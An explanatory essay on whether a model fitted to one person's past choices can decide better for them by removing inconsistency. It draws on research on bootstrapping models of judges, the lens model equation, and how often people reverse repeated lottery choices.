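# Can a model of a person's own past choices decide better for that person by removing inconsistency?

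## What is being proposed, and what would "better" mean?

A personal choice model is a statistical model that an analyst fits to one person's past choices and then uses to choose for that person. The idea comes from research on experts such as doctors, where a statistical model of an expert can outperform the expert. People sometimes choose differently when they face the same options twice, while a fixed formula always makes the same choice. If part of that variation reflects nothing the person cares about, a formula that leaves it out might serve the person better than their own choices would.

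Suppose Ana is looking for a flat, and every evening an agency sends her two listings, one cheaper and the other closer to work. On average, she would pay €7.50 a month in extra rent to cut a minute from her commute. She would pay €10 after an hour on a stalled train, but only €4 after opening her bank statement. Suppose the nearer flat costs €100 more a month and saves twenty minutes. At €7.50 a minute, the saving is worth €150 to her, so she would choose the nearer flat. At €4 a minute, it is worth only €80, so she would choose the cheaper one. Her choice therefore depends on the evening, but a model fitted to several months of her choices would estimate a value close to €7.50 and pick the nearer flat whenever this pair came up.

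The proposal has three steps:

1. Record the person's choices, together with the options on offer each time.
2. Fit a model that splits the appeal of each option into a fixed part, which depends on features such as rent and commute, and a random part, which changes from one occasion to the next.
3. When new options arrive, pick the one with the highest fixed part and ignore the random part.

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) ran a version of this procedure with lotteries. Each participant chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. The experimenters gave those choices to Claude Opus 4.5, a large language model, which chose for the participant in 13 new, similar pairs. One of its picks could determine the participant's bonus. A language model has no fixed part that anyone can read off, so the second step can't be observed, but the rest of the procedure is the same.

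### Judgement, preference, noise

A judgement is an estimate of something that has a correct answer, such as a patient's diagnosis. The only standard for a preferential choice, such as taking one lottery over another, is what the chooser prefers. Real decisions mix the two. Ana makes a judgement when she guesses how long the commute will take, and a preferential choice when she decides how much she minds it. Psychologists call a model fitted to one judge's past judgements a bootstrapping model (unrelated to bootstrap resampling in statistics). A personal choice model applies the same technique to preferential choices.

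In a book passage on Character Lab's *Noise* page, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein treat accuracy as the goal of judgement and divide error into bias and noise. Noise is scatter, and bias is error that recurs in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove it. If Ana always forgets that the outer flat requires a €90 travel pass, averaging two hundred picks won't correct the omission.

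Noise in diagnoses can be measured as scatter around the truth, but a preferential choice has no correct answer to measure from, so noise has to mean variability that reflects nothing the person cares about. Economists disagree about how much variability fits that description. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) analyses people who maximise a mismeasured version of their own utility, which makes the random part of their choices a mistake. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) treats the breadth and variability of a person's choices as part of that person's preferences.

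Inconsistency means choosing differently when the same options return, whereas an axiom violation breaks one of the rules that decision theorists use to define rational choice, such as transitivity (whoever picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C). *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) similarly divides the failures of classical choice theory into systematic departures from its predictions and variability over time. Usage varies, though, and *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) lists "consistency" as one of six axioms, alongside transitivity.

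The distinction between inconsistency and intransitivity matters because a person can show either one without the other. Someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A every week is consistent but intransitive. A model that gives each option a single fixed number cannot reproduce that cycle, so it will change at least one of the three choices, even though the person made each one the same way every time.

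### The logit model

In a random utility model, the utility of option A is U(A) = V(A) + e(A), where V is the fixed part and e is the random part. The person picks whichever option has the higher U at that moment, so they choose A over B when V(A) − V(B) is larger than e(B) − e(A).

To turn this into probabilities, the analyst has to assume a distribution for the random parts. Analysts usually assume that they are independent draws from the same extreme value distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve. Bierlaire shows in *Binary choice* that the difference between two such draws has a logistic distribution, which yields a simple formula known as the logit model.

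P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k·d))

Here d is the difference in fixed utility, V(A) − V(B), and k measures how consistent the person is. Bierlaire applies the formula to a problem close to Ana's, a choice between two ways of travelling, with a weight on the difference in travel time.

Let one unit of utility be worth €50 of monthly rent. The nearer flat comes out €50 ahead of the cheaper one, so d = 1. With k = 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the chance that Ana picks the nearer flat is 1/1.37, or about 73%. On the other 27% of evenings she picks the flat with the lower fixed utility. If her choices on different evenings are independent, the chance that she gives different answers on two evenings is 2 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 39%. A more consistent person with k = 3 would pick the nearer flat 95% of the time, and someone with k = 0 would pick it half the time. The personal choice model picks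 the nearer flat every time, for any k, as long as d is above zero.

Only the product of k and d enters the formula, so doubling every utility and halving k leaves all the probabilities the same. An analyst therefore needs to measure utility in an outside unit, here euros of rent, before calling one person more consistent than another.

*Binary Choice*, a set of lecture slides from the Swiss university EPFL, lists several sources of the random part: unobserved attributes such as mood and experience, errors of measurement, and errors in the form of the model. After fitting, these all end up in the residual, the part of a person's choices that the model does not explain. The residual can therefore contain things the person cares about a great deal, as well as noise. If Ana loves a bright kitchen and the listings have no field for light, her taste for bright kitchens will look random in a model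 fitted only to rents and commutes. Shifts in the weight she gives to commuting also end up in the residual. The plain logit model assumes that the random part has the same spread for every pair, which is only an approximation when a weight shifts.

Economists built these models mainly to describe populations. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) points out that the randomness then comes from which person is drawn from society, and each individual may be perfectly consistent. Applied to one person, the same mathematics describes that person's mind, and it can be interpreted in more than one way. Kovalenko and colleagues distinguish models in which utility fluctuates and the person always maximizes it, models in which utility is fixed and choice is probabilistic, and models in which the person moves between whole sets of preferences. The logit curve is compatible with either of the first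 two, so a good fit does not show whether what Ana wanted changed or she chose imprecisely.

### Four standards for "better"

An external outcome, such as whether a diagnosis proves correct, is the easiest standard to apply where one exists. Economists can create a similar standard for choices in the laboratory with induced-value tasks, in which the experimenter fixes in advance what each option pays, so one option is best for anyone who wants more money. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) set induced-value tasks beside lottery choices because errors in the induced-value tasks can be identified objectively. Outside the laboratory, one could judge Ana's choice of flat by her savings or hours of sleep a year later, but someone would have to decide that savings or sleep were the purpose of the flat.

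Using the person's own stable preferences as the standard avoids that problem. A choice is then better when it goes to the option with the higher fixed utility, whatever the person's weights happen to be. We can use the logit model to calculate how much inconsistency costs on average. At d = 1, Ana picks the wrong flat 27% of the time and each error costs her €50 a month, an average loss of about €13. At d = 0.2, a near tie, she errs 45% of the time but loses only €10, an average of €4.50. At d = 3, an error costs €150 but happens only about 5% of the time, an average of €7. The average loss is greatest at around d = 1.3, where the options differ enough to matter but not enough for the better one to be obvious. All of this assumes that the random part of utility doesn't count towards which option is better.

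Bernheim and colleagues call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's own objectives and a perfect ability to optimise would have chosen differently. They deliberately avoid the word "mistake". Ana may skim the listings because she values an evening off more than a slightly better flat. That isn't a mistake, but someone who could compare the flats without using her time might still find her a better one. The definition also distinguishes three ways a choice can go wrong: misunderstanding the options, judging them by the wrong aims, and failing to find the best one. Applying the same weights every time is a remedy for the third.

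A person can have two stable preferences about the same thing. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of an investment that takes 4 units of utility up front and returns 6 one period later, for a person who halves the value of anything that is not immediate. In advance, both the loss and the return are in the future, so the investment is worth −2 + 3 = 1 and the person plans to make it. When the day comes, the loss counts in full, so the investment is worth −4 + 3 = −1 and the person backs out, every time. A model fitted to the person's plans would invest and a model fitted to their actions would not, though both would accurately reflect a stable pattern.

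A different test is what the person endorses on reflection, meaning the choice they would stand by after seeing the options, their earlier choices and the relevant facts together. Nielsen and Rehbeck begin with a remark by Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, about revising one of his own choices: "In reversing my preference … I have corrected an error." In their experiment, participants see a rule they said they wanted to follow next to their own lottery choices that break it. They can then change the choices, drop the rule, or leave the conflict unresolved.

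Agreement with axioms that the person accepts is a narrower standard, since it concerns how choices fit together and not which option is good. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave acceptance consequences by presenting each axiom as an algorithm that would choose on the participant's behalf. If a participant accepted transitivity and chose A over B and B over C, the algorithm would choose A over C for them. It is essential that the person accepts the axiom. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) discusses the possibility that people consider their own violations rational and keep them deliberately, in which case correcting the violations would improve nothing by their own standards.

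A single decision can be right by one of these standards and wrong by another. Beshears and colleagues describe a worker who invests all her retirement savings in her employer's stock. Suppose she does so every year because she wrongly believes that one company's stock is safer than a diversified fund. Her choices are stable, so a model fitted to them would buy the stock again. Her choices also satisfy transitivity and consistency, both of which she accepts. But she cares about safety and would move the money if someone explained the risk, so the purchase was wrong by the standard of what she would choose on reflection. If the company then prospers for thirty years, the purchase was right as measured by her final wealth.

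Ellis and Huang use a fifth measure, the match rate, which is the share of a person's actual choices that a model predicts correctly. If Ana picks the nearer flat on 73% of evenings, a model that always picks it scores 73%. The remaining 27% counts against the model whether or not Ana was wrong on those evenings.

### Recommending, choosing with a veto, choosing outright

How much authority the model has is separate from how good its choices are. It can recommend an option and leave the decision to the person, make a choice that takes effect unless the person objects in time, or choose outright.

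Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent finds one with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if they had thought of it. This is harmless if the agent only recommends the flight, or if the traveller has a veto and looks at the itinerary in time. If the agent buys a nonrefundable ticket outright, the traveller can't get the money back. Participants in their experiment delegated outright. They decided whether an agent working from their past choices or one working from their written instructions would act for them, and they could not reject any of its picks.

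The model's degree of authority also determines how much inconsistency it can remove. If it only makes recommendations, the mood that would have swayed Ana's choice can still sway whether she accepts them. If it chooses but she can veto, her moods matter only on evenings when she feels strongly enough to object. If it chooses outright, her moods have no effect, but she also can't point out that the nearer flat is above a nightclub, which the listing did not mention.

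## Where there is a right answer, does a model of the judge beat the judge?

On average, the model is slightly more accurate than the judge, but the difference nearly disappears when the judge is an expert. Psychologists have compared the two in medicine, lending, hiring and weather forecasting, where judgments can eventually be checked against outcomes. Whether the result also applies to a choice based on preference, such as Ana's, depends on why the model is more accurate.

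### From corn to graduate admissions

Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, traces the technique to corn judging in the 1910s, when experts rated ears of corn in spring to predict the size of the crop. In 1917 Hughes had experts rate 500 ears and then modelled the ratings of a typical expert. The model matched the experts' ratings closely but correlated only weakly with the actual yield. It also showed that the experts put too much weight on the length of the ear. Hughes did not report how accurate the experts were, so we can't tell whether the model beat them.

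In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, and concluded that the formulas led to better decisions (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*). A formula fitted to what happened to earlier patients may contain knowledge that no clinician has. But a bootstrapping model is fitted only to the clinician's own answers, so it is much less obvious how it could do better than the clinician.

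Some of the early evidence that a model of the judge can beat the judge came from production decisions. In 1963 Bowman estimated rules from managers' past decisions about production and staffing at companies that made ice cream, chocolate, candy and paint. In three of the four cases, the managers would have done better to follow the rule. In 1974 Moskowitz gave 86 managers a simulated production problem, and none of them beat the model of his own decisions. The managers were making decisions rather than estimates, but there was a right answer of sorts because the aim was to keep costs down.

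In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg gave 29 clinicians 11 scores from a personality questionnaire for each of 861 patients and asked them to tell the psychotic patients from the neurotic ones. He fitted a model to each clinician's answers on 123 patients and tested it on the other 738, then repeated this with other sets of 123. The models were more accurate than 79% of the clinicians they imitated. When he fitted the models to only 86 patients, they were more accurate than 72%, and using more than 123 brought no further gain. Armstrong describes the improvement in accuracy as modest.

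Robyn Dawes, who coined the term "bootstrapping", studied the committee that admitted students to the University of Oregon's PhD programme in psychology. The committee sorted applicants into six categories, from immediate rejection to the offer of a fellowship. Dawes fitted a regression to its decisions on 384 applicants, using information such as exam scores, grades and the quality of the applicant's previous university. The model's scores correlated 0.78 with the committee's decisions, and the committee had admitted none of the applicants the model scored in the bottom 55%. A year later Dawes looked at how 19 of the admitted students were doing. The model's scores correlated about twice as strongly with their success as the committee's ratings did.

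The sample was small, with only nineteen students, all of whom the committee had admitted. The committee had rated them all highly, so its ratings varied little, which limits how strongly they can correlate with anything. This probably affects the model's scores less, so the comparison may overstate the model's advantage. Kaufmann and Wittmann's entry for the same study covers 111 decisions and shows a much smaller gain in the correlation, 0.06.

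### Why a copy can beat the original

Suppose Ana judges the commuting time from many flats using three cues: the distance, the number of changes and how often the trains run. Someone then times each journey. An analyst uses the same three cues to fit two linear formulas, one to the true times and one to Ana's judgements.

Psychologists call this set-up the lens model, after work by Egon Brunswik. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that connects the two formulas:

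r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- r, called achievement, is the correlation between Ana's guesses and the true times.
- Re is the correlation between the true times and the formula fitted to them. It measures how predictable journey times are from the three cues.
- Rs is the correlation between Ana's guesses and the formula fitted to them. It is high when she uses the cues in the same way every time.
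- G is the correlation between the outputs of the two formulas, and measures how well her weights match the true ones.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. If Ana knows that one particular line always runs late, her guesses and the true times will both be above their formulas for flats on that line, and C will be positive.

The equation comes from splitting the true times and Ana's guesses each into a part fitted from the cues and a leftover. When both are scaled to have a variance of 1, the fitted part and the leftover have standard deviations Re and √(1 − Re²) for the true times, and Rs and √(1 − Rs²) for the guesses. Regression leftovers have no correlation with the cues, and so none with either fitted part. Therefore only two things contribute to r: the correlation between the two fitted parts and the correlation between the two leftovers, each weighted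 by the standard deviations of its parts.

The bootstrapping model keeps the fitted part of Ana's guess and throws away the leftover. The covariance of the fitted part with the true times is G·Re·Rs, and dividing by its standard deviation, Rs, gives a correlation of G·Re. This is what Ana would achieve if she applied her own weights with perfect consistency and knew nothing beyond the cues. The model therefore beats her when

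G·Re·(1 − Rs) > C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

The left side is the accuracy she loses by straying from her own formula, and the right side is the accuracy she gains from knowledge the formula leaves out.

Karelaia and Hogarth found averages of G = 0.81, Re = 0.79 and Rs = 0.80 across five decades of studies, so the model's correlation with the truth is 0.81 × 0.79 = 0.64. The left side of the condition is 0.64 × 0.20, or about 0.128, and the product of the two square roots on the right is about 0.368. The judge beats the model only if C is above 0.128/0.368, or about 0.35, but the average C in the studies was 0.05.

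The threshold depends on the judge and the task. If Rs rises to 0.95 and the other averages stay the same, a C of 0.17 is enough for the judge to beat the model. If the cues predict the outcome poorly, with Re at 0.5, the threshold is about 0.16. The model's advantage is largest when the judge is erratic and the outcome is predictable. Karelaia and Hogarth's regressions show the same pattern.

Rs, which they call consistency, measures how well a linear formula fits the judge's answers. Suppose Ana adds fifteen minutes for a journey with three changes and nothing for one or two. She could follow that rule exactly, give the same guess every time she sees the same flat, and still have an Rs below 1, because a straight line can't reproduce the jump. Measuring inconsistency directly means showing the judge the same case twice. Libby did this in 1976 with loan officers who were predicting which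 of 60 companies would go bankrupt. He repeated ten of the companies, and 89% of the ratings were the same both times. A linear model of a judge drops both her inconsistency and any consistent rule of hers that isn't linear. When the model beats her, the combined effect of dropping both was an improvement.

### How large the gain is

Karelaia and Hogarth collected 78 papers from 1954 to 2006, covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. In their working paper, which preceded the 2008 journal version, the judges had an average correlation of 0.55 with the outcome, and models of those judges had an average of 0.64. If judgements and outcomes follow a bell curve, a judge with a correlation of 0.55 would correctly pick which of two random cases has the higher outcome about 69% of the time, and a model with a correlation of 0.64 would do so about 72% of the time.

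The averages hide large differences between kinds of judges and tasks:

| Tasks in Karelaia and Hogarth's review | Judge | Model | C | Model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice judges | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Expert judges | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Laboratory | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Field | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Experimenter supplies the cues | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
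| Judge has to find or assess the cues | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

(Because of rounding and missing values, the gains do not always equal the difference between the first two columns.)

The model's gain is smaller where C is larger. Experts, people working in the field and people who gather their own information all seem to know things that the formula leaves out. Based on the averages, experts would match their own models if their C were about 0.23. Their actual C was 0.17, so they come close to beating their models.

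The overall average of 0.05 for C is also probably too low. Many experimental papers reported no value for C, and Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero for those. They argue that the experimenters had generated the outcomes from the cues plus random error, so a judge couldn't have useful knowledge outside the formula. That is reasonable for the experiments, but we can learn little from the resulting average about a person with years of experience of the case at hand.

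Kaufmann and Wittmann left out studies in which the judges received feedback or had a chance to learn, because people outside the laboratory rarely get accurate feedback. Across 52 tasks from 35 studies, the model's average gain over the judge was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.13. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the interval for experts includes zero. They report that the model did better in 42 of the 52 tasks, but their list of results, rounded to two decimals, has only 35 gains, with six ties and 11 losses.

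They also estimated the gain without measurement error and similar distortions, which was 0.23 for a slightly smaller set of tasks. In that calculation experts gained more than novices (0.22 against 0.17), the reverse of the uncorrected result. The corrected figure estimates correlations under perfect measurement, so it isn't the improvement that a hospital or bank would see by switching to a model. Still, the reversal suggests some caution about the claim that experts have little to gain.

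Armstrong's review covers eleven direct comparisons. The model predicted better than the judge in eight, equally well in two and worse in one. The exception was a study in the Israeli military, where 116 interviewers had rated 26,197 conscripts on their chances of "success". The interviewers' ratings had a correlation of 0.230 with later disciplinary record, compared with 0.216 for their models. Interviewers gave credit for independence, which does not obviously help predict who will stay out of military prison, and the models gave that credit consistently.

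One of the eight wins for the models was first reported as a loss. Libby concluded that his loan officers spotted bankruptcies better than their models did, with the models ahead in only 23% of comparisons. Goldberg then pointed out that a few companies had extreme financial ratios, which distort a linear regression. After he transformed the data, the models were ahead in 72%. So the result can depend on whether the analyst chose a suitable form for the model, and an analyst without outcomes to check against might not notice a poor choice.

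The three reviews are not independent, since at least five of Armstrong's eleven studies are also in Kaufmann and Wittmann's list. Armstrong counts one of these shared studies, of insurance sales managers, as a negligible gain, while Kaufmann and Wittmann record it as a loss of 0.08.

In five of Armstrong's eleven comparisons, researchers also tested the model on the same cases they had fitted it to. G·Re has this weakness too, because it describes how well the fitted weights do on the cases used to fit them. Karelaia and Hogarth accept that only new cases can establish a model's validity. Overfitting is less of a danger here than in ordinary forecasting, because the analyst fits the model to the judge's answers and not to the outcomes. But weights estimated from 30 or 40 answers are rough, so the model will do worse on new cases than G·Re suggests. Goldberg's study of clinicians is reassuring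 because he used separate patients for the test.

### Consistency or the judge's own weights?

A bootstrapping model uses the judge's weights but, unlike the judge, applies them the same way in every case. The comparisons above don't show whether the gain comes from this consistency or from the judge's weights. One way to find out is to test formulas that apply other weights just as consistently.

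In 1974, Dawes and Corrigan went back to the data from four earlier studies, including Goldberg's clinicians and the Oregon committee, put the cues on a common scale, and gave each one the same weight. These equal-weight models did better than the bootstrapping models. Dawes and Corrigan also tried random weights, requiring only that each have the right sign, so that better grades could never count against an applicant. On average, the random-weight models matched or beat the human judges in all five settings.

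*Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) repeated the test with 847 candidates for management jobs at a financial company and a food retailer. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then used their judgement to combine the seven ratings into an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel combined the same seven ratings using random positive weights. One version applied a single set of weights to every candidate, and the other drew a new set for each candidate. They ran each version 10,000 times and compared the results with supervisors' later ratings of job performance.

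| Correlation with later job performance | Financial company | Food retailer, 1980–88 | Food retailer, 1989–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Random weights, new for each candidate (average) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Random weights, same for all candidates (average) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best-fitting weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
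| Fixed random formulas that beat the psychologists | 77% | 100% | 100% |

At the food retailer, every one of the 10,000 fixed random formulas beat the psychologists, who did about as well as formulas that changed at random from one candidate to the next. At the financial company the psychologists nearly matched the average fixed formula. (The figures for the best-fitting weights are somewhat too high, because Yu and Kuncel estimated and tested those weights on the same candidates.)

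Yu and Kuncel take this as evidence that consistency matters more than the choice of weights. Fixed weights clearly helped, but Yu and Kuncel pooled the ratings of 23 to 30 psychologists in each sample, because each psychologist had assessed too few candidates to analyse separately. If one psychologist gives most weight to leadership and another to motivation, the pooled ratings will look inconsistent even if each of them applies the same rule every time. Some of the gain must come from removing disagreement between people, which a model of one person can't do.

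Weights matter so little because, in most of these tasks, the cues tend to agree. For example, one formula might give the first of two cues twice the weight of the second, while another does the reverse. If the two cues have a correlation of 0.5, the formulas' scores have a correlation of 0.93, and they will rank most candidates alike. If the cues are uncorrelated, the scores still have a correlation of 0.80. In all the field studies that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, the cues overlapped to some degree. Someone who communicates well often leads well too, so a hiring formula can be quite wrong about which matters more and still pick good candidates.

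The two formulas agree less when the cues conflict. If the cues have a correlation of −0.5, the formulas' scores have a correlation of only 0.50, and at −0.8 the scores have none at all. Cheaper flats tend to have longer commutes, because landlords charge more for a short one. In every pair the agency sends Ana, one flat is cheaper and the other is closer to work, so the right choice depends on how much a minute is worth to her. A model that values a minute at €3 will value twenty minutes at €60, and will choose the cheaper flat over one that is twenty minutes closer but costs €100 more. It would be perfectly consistent but wrong for Ana, who values those twenty minutes at €150 on average.

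The evidence on judgement shows only that a fixed rule with sensible signs often beats a person who combines the cues afresh each time. It gives little reason to model that particular person, since adding up the cues does as well or better. For preferential choice, the person's own weights matter more than having a fixed rule. A fixed rule is easy to come by, but its weights make it right for Ana and wrong for her neighbour.

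An analyst may not need to know those weights precisely. Rough weights were good enough in a 1961 experiment, in which Yntema and Torgerson trained six people to judge the "worth" of ellipses that differed in size, shape and colour. The participants' judgements had an average correlation of 0.84 with the true worth, and bootstrapping models of those judgements reached 0.89. Models built from the weights that the participants said they used also reached 0.89. But the experimenters had made every combination of size, shape and colour equally common, so the cues didn't conflict in the way that rent and distance do.

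A study of criminal sentencing comes closer to preferential choice, because its target was the decisions themselves. Simester and Brodie modelled the sentences that 38 New Zealand judges gave to sex offenders, using 67 cases to build the model and 22 to test it. Equal weights predicted the sentences about as well as fitted weights. But the model pooled all 38 judges, and averaging over many people can hide the differences in weights that a personal choice model is supposed to capture.

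### Can the method work without a known answer?

If an analyst has the outcomes, a formula fitted to them should usually do better than a bootstrapping model, and Armstrong cites a study of advertising sales at *Time* magazine in which it did. Bootstrapping is most useful when the outcomes aren't known yet, as with a new product or an untried treatment.

In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981), Colin Camerer combined the lens model equation with data from earlier studies and concluded that bootstrapping improves judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions. He therefore argued that one can apply it "blindly" where information about the criterion (the right answer) is missing or vague.

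When outcomes are missing, the argument is a reasonable extrapolation. In tasks where researchers could measure C, it was usually too small for the judge to beat the model, so an analyst who can't measure C in a new task can guess that it is small there too. That guess is safer for a novice than for an expert, given the results above, and it's a poor one for a judge with good private information. Meehl's classic example of such information was a broken leg, which would overturn any formula's prediction about what someone will do that evening. Armstrong notes that no researcher had found such cases to be a serious problem in practice. Yu and Kuncel add that they are rare by definition and that people tend to see them where there are none.

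In *Improving out-of-population prediction*, Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came close to a direct test. They asked 1,440 people in the United States to forecast the average high temperature for each month in three cities: one in the United States, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern hemisphere. Participants had no past temperatures for these cities and received no feedback. Half could consult the temperature curve of a large American city of their choice, which might be a poor guide to a place like Johannesburg or Sydney.

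The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each participant's twelve forecasts for a city and used the curve in place of the forecasts. They used the true temperatures only to check the results, not to fit the curves. When participants could not consult the American curves, their forecasts were off by 16.1°F on average, and bootstrapping reduced the error by 0.75°F. When they could, the average error was 12.7°F and the reduction was 0.63°F. The gain was largest for cities in the southern hemisphere, with no clear gain for American cities.

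That is an improvement of roughly 5% without using any outcomes, which fits Camerer's word "slightly". But it's a rather special case, because the curve relies on temperatures changing gradually over the year. A forecast for May that is far out of line with those for April and June is probably a slip, and averaging the forecasts for neighbouring months had a similar effect. Hardy and colleagues also used each curve only for the months and the city it was fitted to, so their result shows that smoothing removes error, but not that a model of a person's judgement transfers to new cases. Smoothing also can't correct a consistent mistaken belief, such as thinking that July is hot in Sydney.

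A vague criterion is harder to deal with than a missing one. The Israeli interviewers rated conscripts' chances of "success", and the researchers checked those ratings against disciplinary offences. Independence may well help a soldier succeed in some other sense, such as promotion. If so, the interviewers and their models predicted success better than the correlations suggest, and the ranking of the two might change. Researchers can use the lens model equation to compare them only after deciding what counts as success.

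Kaufmann and Wittmann looked separately at tasks with a subjective criterion. The average gain was 0.03, compared with 0.08 for objective criteria, but they had only four such tasks, and the confidence interval runs from −0.19 to 0.25, so the data are compatible with a large gain or a large loss. The criteria were also subjective only in a limited sense. In two of the tasks, for example, the judge could be wrong because someone else had supplied the right answer. In one, 13 physicians judged the severity of heart failure, and the researchers compared their answers with those of another physician. In the other, 40 general practitioners decided whether to prescribe an antidepressant, and the standard was an expert on the guidelines.

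For preferences, nobody else can supply the criterion. Camerer's argument depends on a criterion that exists even though nobody has measured it, because G, Re and C are all correlations with that criterion or with parts of it. Ana's future commuting time is such a criterion. It is much less clear that there is a fact about which flat she should prefer, separate from what she prefers.

An analyst can still put Ana's preferences into the equation. Suppose she rates each flat out of 100, and the analyst fits a linear formula to her ratings. If the analyst treats the fitted ratings as the right answers, G and Re are both 1. The model then correlates perfectly with the right answers and Ana's correlation is Rs, so the model wins whenever her ratings depart from it at all. If the analyst instead treats the ratings she actually gave as the right answers, her correlation is 1 and the model's is Rs,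 so the model loses by the same amount. Her ratings are the same in both calculations, so the winner depends only on which criterion the analyst chooses.

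## How often do people choose differently when a choice is repeated, and why?

When people choose between the same two lotteries again days or weeks later, they usually reverse 20% to 30% of their choices. Reversals are rare when one option is plainly better and common when each option has something in its favour. A personal choice model that always picks the option the person usually chose removes all these reversals. This helps if a reversal was a mistake, but it can do harm if the person had a reason to switch.

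### Reversal rates

At Harvard in 1948 and 1949, the statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychology student Philip Nogee tried to measure how much people value money. According to *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964), they offered a person the same bet several times and recorded how often the person accepted it. If the person accepted half the time, they assumed the person was indifferent between betting and not betting. Their method relied on inconsistency, because they couldn't tell how much someone liked a bet that the person always accepted.

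Later economists treated the variation as a nuisance to be modelled. In 1994 Hey and Orme fitted a utility function and a random error to each participant's choices separately, which is close to building a personal choice model, although they wanted to describe the choices and not to make them. As Braga recounts in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, they concluded that expected utility plus noise was a reasonable approximation. (The expected utility of a lottery is the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities.)

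Kovalenko and colleagues measured this variation in a Berlin experiment. They had 142 people choose from 91 pairs of lotteries, then face the same pairs in reverse order about two weeks later. One of the lotteries determined part of each participant's pay, which gave them a reason to choose carefully. On average, participants reversed just over 29% of their choices. Earlier studies had mostly found rates of 20% to 30%, with some tasks close to 50%. The group's overall preferences hardly changed, with a different lottery becoming the more popular one in only four of the 91 pairs.

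A reversal rate of 29% implies that people go against their usual favourite in 18% to 29% of choices, if each choice is independent. Someone who picks the favourite with probability p each time will reverse with probability 2p(1 − p). If p is the same for every pair, a reversal rate of 29% gives p = 0.82, so 18% of choices go against the favourite. If the person is certain about some pairs and evenly torn about the rest, the share rises to 29%. A model that knew every favourite would therefore match only 71% to 82% of the person's own choices.

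Sifar and Srivastava (2022), in *Over‑precise Predictions Cannot Identify Good Choice Models*, asked 58 people on a university campus to choose between a risky and a safe option in 30 problems a week for three weeks. Half of the first week's problems were repeated in the second week and the other half in the third. The researchers measured each person's agreement with their own earlier answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The median was 0.32. This corresponds to reversing 34% of choices for someone who takes the risky option half the time, and 29% for someone who takes it 30% of the time.

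Still, people's own earlier answers predicted their choices better than a general formula did. Sifar and Srivastava took the winning model from an earlier prediction contest, which made the same prediction for everyone, fitted it to one round of answers and tested it on the other. It reached a kappa of only 0.10 to 0.14. So the choices are noisy, but they also contain stable differences between people, which a personal choice model needs.

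People also give unstable answers to questions with much more at stake. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the comparisons in later sessions. The researchers warn that if the answers change between sessions, an AI tool fitted to them may not reflect the participants' moral values.

### Where the reversals happen

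In the Berlin experiment, people rarely reversed their choice when nearly everyone preferred the same lottery, and reversed most often when the group split evenly. Kovalenko and colleagues predicted the reversal rate for each pair with the formula 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the group who chose the more popular lottery. The formula matched the pattern well without any fitting, but it predicted too many reversals for evenly split pairs. It assumes that each person chooses the more popular lottery with probability p, but some even splits arise because half the people firmly prefer one lottery and half firmly prefer the other.

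Most people are undecided over some range of choices. *The Physics of Preference* (Maksymov and Pogrebna, 2023) presents data from five experiments at the University of Warwick. In one, 101 people chose between a 70% chance of £15 and a sure amount, which ranged from £4 to £12, and made each choice four times. Most people always took the lottery when the sure amount was low and always took the money when it was high. In between was an "imprecision interval", where the same person sometimes took one and sometimes the other. In this experiment 90% of participants had such an interval, and across all five the share ranged from 73% to 98%. A model of a person's past choices replaces the interval with a single cut-off.

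The best-known experiment on repeated choices suggests that closeness in value only partly explains why people waver between two options. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2017), Agranov and Ortoleva gave 80 students in Los Angeles ten pairs of lotteries. Each pair came up repeatedly, with other questions in between, and nobody told the students to expect repeats. In three of the pairs, one lottery "dominated" the other, meaning it was at least as good whatever happened. Three more were "easy", with one lottery clearly more attractive, and four were "hard".

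When the students answered each hard question three times, between 39% and 51% varied their answer to any given one. With two options, a student who varied chose one option twice and the other once, so two of the three pairs of answers disagree. The reversal rate between any two answers was therefore 26% to 34%, in line with the other experiments. At most 6% of students varied on any dominated or easy question.

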